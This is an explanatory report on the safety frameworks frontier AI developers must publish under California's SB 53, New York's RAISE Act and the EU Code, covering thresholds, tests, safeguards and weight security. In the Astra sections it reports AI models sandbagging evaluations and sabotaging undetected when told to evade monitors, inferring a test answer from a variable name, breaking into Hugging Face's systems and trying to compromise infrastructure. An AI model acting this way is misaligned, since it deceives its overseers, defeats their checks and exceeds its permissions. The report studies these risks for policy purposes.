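# Safety and security frameworks at frontier AI companies: what they contain, what is published and who may read the rest

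## What a safety framework is and which laws require one

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states what would show that a model could help cause a catastrophe, how it will test for that ability and what it will do if it finds it. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models, began writing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require such documents or rely on them. California and New York use the term "frontier AI framework", earlier American bills used "safety and security protocol", and the EU's code uses "Safety and Security Framework". Developers may leave parts of the text out of the published version, and much of the dispute about frameworks is over how much they may withhold and who can read the withheld parts.

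California's SB 53 defines a safety framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws). The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, from capability thresholds to the protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but sets no standard for any of them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis for its hearing of 11 September 2025, developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but they decide the content.

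### The model report and the confidential filing

People often confuse the framework with two other documents. One is the model report, which companies usually call a system card or model card and California law calls a transparency report. It covers a single model, and the developer publishes it on or before the model's release. A large developer must include a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The other document is a confidential filing that the developer sends to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. It summarises any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its own models. SB 53 exempts the filing from the state's public records law.

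Suppose a developer decides that any model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs stronger safeguards. The developer puts that rule in its framework. If it finds that a particular model came close to having this ability, it includes the result in that model's report. If the company's own researchers have been using the model for months, the filing includes a summary of its assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use.

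The division matters most for models that a developer never releases. California requires a developer to publish a model report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties. Lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. A developer could therefore run its most capable system internally for a year without publishing a report on it. Earlier versions of the bill would have made assessments of internal use public. The committee lists the removal of this provision among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

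### What counts as a catastrophe

The duties in SB 53 mostly hang on one term. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or in which property damage or loss exceeds $1 billion. In that incident the model must also be doing at least one of the following:

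- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, had a human done it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both a certain scale of harm and a certain type of conduct. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, lists them as four alternatives, which would make the law much broader than it is. The statute also excludes information already publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It does not count a fall in a company's share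 value as property damage.

The words "single incident" narrow the scope considerably. A thousand unconnected frauds that together cost $2 billion would presumably fall outside it, as would large-scale political manipulation that injured nobody. The EU regime is broader and also covers manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI regimes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

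### From company policy to statute

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies tied stronger safeguards to stated levels of dangerous capability, but no regulator was responsible for enforcing these commitments.

In May 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. CSIS counts 20 signatories. It ranks the commitments among the lightest of the nine regimes it compared, but they contain the four elements it found in every regime: a written framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk, and publication of the framework, redacted or summarised if necessary.

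Voluntary publication did not produce comparable documents. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern these models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described "systemic opacity in key areas" and an industry that had not yet settled on norms for transparency. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with published information, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation.

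The legislature made a similar point in the findings that open SB 53. It credited the major developers with making published frameworks an industry best practice, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The statute gives no count of frameworks or gaps to support this judgement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained more specifically that model cards vary so much in depth that some models can look inherently safer than others when they are not.

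### The laws in order

California's first attempt, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have required much more than publication. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a measure of the computing involved. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, a way to shut the model down completely, and an outside auditor. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state board to issue rules. Developers would have given redacted records to the public and the attorney general, who could have requested the unredacted versions. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

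The EU had enacted its AI Act a few months earlier. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. Providers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice of July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter calls for a framework. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs. The Commission's AI Office oversees compliance.

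Newsom signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can become a frontier developer by continuing to train an existing model. Every frontier developer must publish a basic model report and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a framework.

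To get the bill passed, Wiener dropped the requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law still makes a large developer liable if it fails to comply with its own framework, which may matter more than either change. Before 2026, a company could break its published policy without breaching any frontier AI law in California. The company still writes the policy and can weaken it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The liability gives a cautious legal department some reason to promise less in the first place.

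New York's law was initially stricter than California's but was amended to resemble it closely. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's description of the bill before she signed it, that version applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing and barred them from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, which she signed on 27 March 2026. It adopted California's two thresholds, and the final act uses California's language on frameworks and much of its language on model reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists no equivalent ban among the final obligations.

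New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes evading control only if this happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". California's definition doesn't have this condition, which is circular because it uses the term being defined. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write regulations, including further publication requirements. No California agency has a similar power over frameworks. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the definitions of who and what the law covers.

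The Illinois legislature approved SB 315 in 2026. CSIS describes it as similar in structure to the California and New York laws, with one substantial addition, a requirement that developers undergo third-party evaluation. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act included this requirement, but lawmakers removed it. The final California and New York laws only require developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

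Coverage and penalties in California, New York and the EU compare as follows.

| Measure | Status | Who must have a framework or protocol | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Attorney general | 10% of the model's computing cost; 30% for repeat offences |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act 2024; Code July 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 operations) that follow the Code | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
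| SB 53 | In force 1 January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Signed 19 December 2025; amended before taking effect | Developers with at least $100 million in computing costs | Attorney general | $10 million; $30 million for later violations |
| RAISE Act as amended | In force 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |

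A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework in California. Under the EU Act, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million. The American laws that passed therefore depend less on the size of the fine than on developers not wanting an attorney general to sue them over their own safety promises. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones that became law mirror what the industry was already doing.

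### Federal law and the courts

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts (overrides) it. As of early December 2026, no federal statute does so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were still legislating without a comprehensive federal law. No court ruling appears to have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois either.

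Federal attempts to block state AI laws have so far come mainly from the executive branch. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The department planned to argue that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

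Under the same order, the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, after the Commerce Department released an evaluation. In June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, complained that Commerce's delay had left the Commission waiting. The Federal Trade Commission voted on 1 July to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would impliedly preempt conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency lacks that authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

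The Colorado dispute is the nearest thing to a test case. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. The Washington Legal Foundation counts this as the task force's first victory, but Colorado replaced its law in May before any court had ruled, so the case set no precedent. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause to challenge a statute on discrimination by AI systems. That argument does not obviously apply to a duty to publish a safety framework. xAI also argued that forced disclosure is compelled speech and that a state may not regulate conduct beyond its borders, and those arguments might apply more readily.

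The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 for developers above 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast, the original text would bar states from placing any "new substantive obligations" on developers for incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about risk. Those topics make up most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but she has not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, now that Democrats have won both chambers.

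A federal law that overrode state law would probably still require a framework. The frontier provisions of an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely track the three state measures, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Redacting, summarising and omitting

A developer can comply with these laws and still withhold a great deal from readers by redacting, summarising or omitting information. Redaction means removing text from the published document while keeping the full text. SB 53 permits it on stated grounds, such as trade secrets and public safety. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those grounds allow, and keep the original for five years. Summarising means publishing a shorter account of a fuller document, without marking where detail was left out. SB 53 requires developers to retain redacted information,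 but does not extend that duty to detail left out of a summary. Omission means leaving a matter out altogether, so there is no fuller text to inspect.

A company might, for example, have an internal rule that it will halt a release if novices using the model complete 40% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure. A redacted version would black out the figure and give a reason. In a summarised version, the company might promise to halt the release if the model gives novices "substantial help". A company that had never set a figure could publish the same words, so an outsider could not tell whether one existed without seeing the internal document.

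How much this matters depends on the reader. The public, which includes competitors and would-be attackers, can read only what the developer puts on its website. An independent reviewer, such as an auditor or outside evaluator, may see more under a confidentiality agreement. An official, such as one in an attorney general's office or the EU's AI Office, may have legal power to obtain documents. A reviewer or official with access to the full text can check a redacted figure, but no one can check a figure the company never chose.

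## Setting thresholds, testing models and choosing safeguards

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten subjects. The table lists them in statutory order, as AGORA reproduces the statute, alongside the nearest commitments in the Safety and Security chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025). The match is approximate because the Code came first and divides the work differently.

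| Subject in SB 53 | Nearest commitment in the EU Code |
|---|---|
| 1. Building standards and industry best practice into the framework | 1: a "state-of-the-art" framework |
| 2. Setting capability thresholds and assessing models against them | 2, 3 and 4: identifying risks, analysing them and setting criteria for accepting them |
| 3. Applying safeguards according to the results | 5: safety mitigations |
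| 4. Reviewing assessments and safeguards when deciding on release or extensive internal use | 4: deciding whether to proceed |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | 3: model evaluations |
| 6. Revisiting and updating the framework | 1: updating the framework |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | 6: security mitigations |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | 9: serious incident reporting |
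| 9. Internal governance | 8: allocation of responsibility |
| 10. Managing risk from internal use | 4 and 5: decisions on use, and mitigations across the model's life |

The first four subjects cover the steps from a concern about a model to the decision on releasing it. The EU Code goes further than California's SB 53 on that decision, because its signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to continue developing, offering or using the model. SB 53 contains no test of acceptability. A developer that wrote "our chief executive reads the test results and then decides" would arguably have described an approach to the fourth subject, even if a poor one. The statute also does not define using a model "extensively" inside the company, so each company decides how much internal use requires a review.

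### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks. It wrote one to comply with the law. The other, the better known *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is the company's own policy. Its second version, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be current. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but no new version seems to have followed by early December.

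OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no date or version number, as its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

This split could matter in court, because SB 53's liability for breaking a framework applies to the governance document. If the company broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general would probably need another ground for suing, such as the statute's ban on materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk. The two documents overlap heavily, though. For example, Tier 3, the top cyber tier in the governance document, has almost the same wording as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework.

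Outside standards settle few of the choices developers make about thresholds, testing and safeguards. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and by the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards institute. It also draws on a proposal for responsible scaling policies from METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models. For information security it relies on ISO 27001 and related standards, and auditors can certify that a company meets them. No comparable standard defines how much help with a pathogen is too much for a model to give, so each developer has to set that limit itself.

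### Naming a risk and stating a threshold

A developer begins by naming a risk and working out a threat model, an account of who might do what with the system. OpenAI names four risks in its governance framework: cyberattack, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company can name a risk without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation because it thinks it can handle that risk better by monitoring after release. Its weapons safeguards mainly address biological and chemical threats, with OpenAI arguing that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

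For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches Tier 2 when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means relative to what they could have done without the model, and OpenAI fixes the comparison at the tools available in 2021. If each model were instead compared with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a large increase in danger without any single model reaching the threshold.

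Tier 3 covers a model that enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". It also covers a model that can carry out the whole process of producing a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to the equipment.

In cyber, Tier 2 includes automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A model reaches Tier 3 if it can find and develop "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" on its own. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches Tier 3 if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. These definitions contain no numbers, and "many", "hardened" and "critical" all need interpreting.

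The governance framework treats self-improvement as a form of loss of control and has no separate tiers for automated AI research. Its top loss-of-control tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. The Preparedness Framework has a separate category for self-improvement and includes a numerical threshold, which is rare. One way for a model to reach the Critical level is to produce a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

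### How the other companies draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and replaced version 3.3, in effect since 26 May. The current structure dates from a rewrite that Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February. The policy now centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, and it opens with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic built earlier versions around AI Safety Levels, graded sets of safeguards that now have an appendix of notes.

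Anthropic calls this policy voluntary. Like OpenAI, it wrote a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy set explicit thresholds for weapons and AI research, but no formal threshold for cyberattacks. The lower weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, which is close to OpenAI's Tier 2. The lower threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Deciding whether a model meets any of these thresholds requires judgement, though the research threshold is more concrete because it refers to an existing job.

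Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published frameworks in 2025. SB 53 has since required large developers to review theirs every year, so the current texts may differ from these:

- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3 of September 2025, sets "critical capability levels". For both weapons and cyberattack, it asks whether a model gives attackers enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale. For AI research, one level is the ability to automate the work of any team at Google that is improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. None of these levels contains a figure.
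- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta asks whether the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario leading to one of them, or would only provide significant help. It sets no threshold for automated AI research.
- xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 does give a number. The company's criterion for release is that the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. It has no threshold for automated AI research either.

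xAI's number is easier to check than the others' adjectives, but it measures something else. It shows how often the finished system answers questions it ought to refuse, and leaves open what the model could do if somebody got past the refusals. The result also depends on which questions xAI puts on the list. A vaguer threshold on capability may tell a reader more about the danger, provided that the company shows how it applied it.

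OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common capability limits for AI companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), published on 1 December. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds a limit. To set the limits, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

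### Choosing tests

No company can test a biological threshold directly, since that would mean handing a novice a model and waiting for a pathogen. Developers use proxies instead. OpenAI's working assumption is that novices get stuck mainly on laboratory skill, especially on the tacit knowledge that experienced people rarely write down. It therefore tests whether a model can diagnose failed experiments, and sets an "indicative threshold" for each test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model report for the system it released on 3 September, gives these results for the High level, the Preparedness Framework's counterpart to Tier 2:

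| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

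OpenAI set the threshold for three of the tests at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the tacit knowledge test, it used the score from choosing the experts' most common answer to each question. OpenAI counts three of the four tests as passed and, as a precaution, treats Astra as High.

I'm not sure the numbers carry as much weight as their decimal places suggest.<br>

The expert groups were small. The 36.4% figure comes from 12 people, so the 80th percentile depends on the scores of the best two or three. On raw scores Astra passes only two of the tests, and the tacit knowledge result depends entirely on how OpenAI counts refusals. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests Astra passed have become too easy to be useful, and may retire them. All four tests involve written answers, and OpenAI accepts that studies of people working in a real laboratory could change its conclusion.

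The tests for the Critical level in biology are newer and harder to calibrate. OpenAI uses four prediction tasks, three of them introduced with Astra. In one, the model predicts how single changes to a human protein affect its function. In another, it predicts how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four tasks. Its best score on the coronavirus task was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI says that thresholds for the three new tasks are difficult to set, and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

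Companies keep changing their tests because older ones can turn out to be flawed. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI retired the test after some interim versions of the model inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" in the test environment that only one would bind.

These thresholds appear in the model report. In the governance framework, OpenAI commits only to determining the relevant performance levels in advance. It can therefore presumably replace a test or change its pass mark without modifying the document that SB 53 requires it to follow or publishing a justification.

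For AI research, the card reports that Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs that had come up in OpenAI's experiments and taken its researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High.

### Leaving a margin

A test can easily understate what a model can do. The model may refuse to answer, the testers may prompt it badly, or somebody may later build better tools around it. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A company can allow for refusals by counting them as successes or by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has trained not to refuse.

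The broadest margin is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. OpenAI has done this even with no direct evidence of a crossing. It has also prepared for a threshold before any model reached it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. At that pace, a company that waited for clear evidence that a model had crossed the threshold might have had no safeguards ready.

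The width of the margin is still a matter of judgement. OpenAI's governance framework calls for "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify their size. A superseded edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which also requires a judgement about how far is enough.

### Deciding which safeguards suffice

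Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

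Safeguards are harder to measure than capabilities because attackers can keep trying. In one of the tests in the Astra card, the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series, so the result depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a model resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others, it would withstand a hundred in a row only about 37% of the time. A refusal rate therefore means little without assumptions about how persistent the attacker is and what other safeguards apply when the model fails to refuse.

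OpenAI's governance framework requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is probably the most useful record for anyone checking the decision later. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The company aspires to develop this documentation into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

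OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out safety reviews between the stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations from these reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to limited access

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cyber. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI had never rated a model above High in cyber. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

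In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold then and resumed on 28 August. The effect of the threshold is hard to separate from that of the break-in, since both pushed OpenAI towards the same precautions.

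OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, that the model met the Critical threshold. Automated tests alone could not have established this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but it may have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a version of the test with 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

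The stronger evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or direction. According to the OpenAI system card, the model attacked a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system, with access to the source code and up to 64 subordinate agents. It took 29 hours to break a build of the browser that lacked some of the commercial version's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the kernel in less than 12 hours.

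Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. It found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

One browser and one kernel are not "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the card gives no pass mark for any of its cyber tests. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have used Irregular's findings to argue that Astra fell short. OpenAI read its own wording cautiously and accepted some delay, although a less cautious reading was possible.

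OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough against both people misusing the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. On misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers also screen for abuse. On unauthorised actions, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but did not state what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

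OpenAI monitors Astra partly by checking its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but this safeguard has become less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra reveals less in that reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI considers this tolerable for now because the model's alignment has improved, meaning that it follows its instructions more reliably. That argument depends on the alignment tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a model with no observed failures is not necessarily reliable across settings.

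Much of the remaining protection came from restricting access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that everyone else could use the model for defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, but that OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits. The August and September posts do not say who made the Critical designation or who decided to release the model.

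Since then, a Critical rating has still not ruled out release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model built specifically to find and exploit security flaws. About two weeks later, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

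## Protecting model weights, controlling internal use and assigning responsibility

Restricting access to a model, as OpenAI did with Astra, works only while the developer controls the weights. Anyone who copied them could run the model on other computers and retrain it to stop refusing, and OpenAI's classifiers would have no effect on the copy. SB 53 separately requires a framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to the statute's text in AGORA. An intruder who modified the weights might plant behaviour that the developer's tests would miss.

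### Which attackers to plan for

Measures that stop a criminal looking for an easy target may do little against an intelligence service, which can recruit an employee or spend years preparing. A promise of strong security therefore means little unless the developer specifies which attackers the security is meant to stop.

The best-known scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research institute RAND that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites. RAND defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop:

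| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, pursuing a top priority |

A company can't prove that its security would stop a government that hasn't yet tried to break in. It has to base its case on its controls and on simulated attacks, so the security level it claims is closer to an aim than a measurement.

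Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) names a RAND level only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds. The first is when a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, and the second is when it could automate AI research. Anthropic's own plans for these thresholds do not include a commitment to reach SL4. For weapons, it will extend its existing protections to more uses of its models. For automated research, it will complete "moonshot" projects to look for better defences against the best-resourced attackers.

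Anthropic first applied the existing protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists preventing theft of the weights as one of their aims. ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3. Eight days before announcing the protections, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

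Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through theft, and said few employees could steal the weights. The argument seems to assume that a thief would not share the weights, but one disgruntled employee who posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model.

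Anthropic has disclosed more about its controls. In October 2024 it published a non-binding list of the measures it planned for ASL-3. Several people would have to authorise access to the weights, and access would be temporary. Employees would need a hardware key and a stated reason. The company also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices. By July 2026, Anthropic reported that it protected its models with two-party controls, under which nobody can act alone. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes another measure, a limit on outbound network traffic. The weights of a large model are a very large file, so such a limit slows copying and gives the company more time to notice it.

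OpenAI's governance framework has a section on security and relies on ISO 27001. Certification under that standard shows that a company manages security systematically, but not which attackers it could stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported measures that OpenAI introduced while developing Astra, including encryption of the weights, isolated testing environments and tighter limits on network access. These give a better idea of what OpenAI does, but not of how well the measures would hold up against a particular attacker.

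METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes weight security among the elements it compares across twelve developers' policies. The 2025 frameworks of three other companies vary widely on this point:

- Google DeepMind recommends a RAND level for each of its main capability thresholds, from SL2 for weapons and cyberattack to SL4 for fully automated AI research.
- xAI aims for security that would stop a motivated attacker who is not working for a state.
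- Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

Google DeepMind is the easiest company to hold to its version, since an auditor could compare its controls with the ones RAND lists for each security level. Meta's promise is hard to break because it is qualified by what is commercially practicable.

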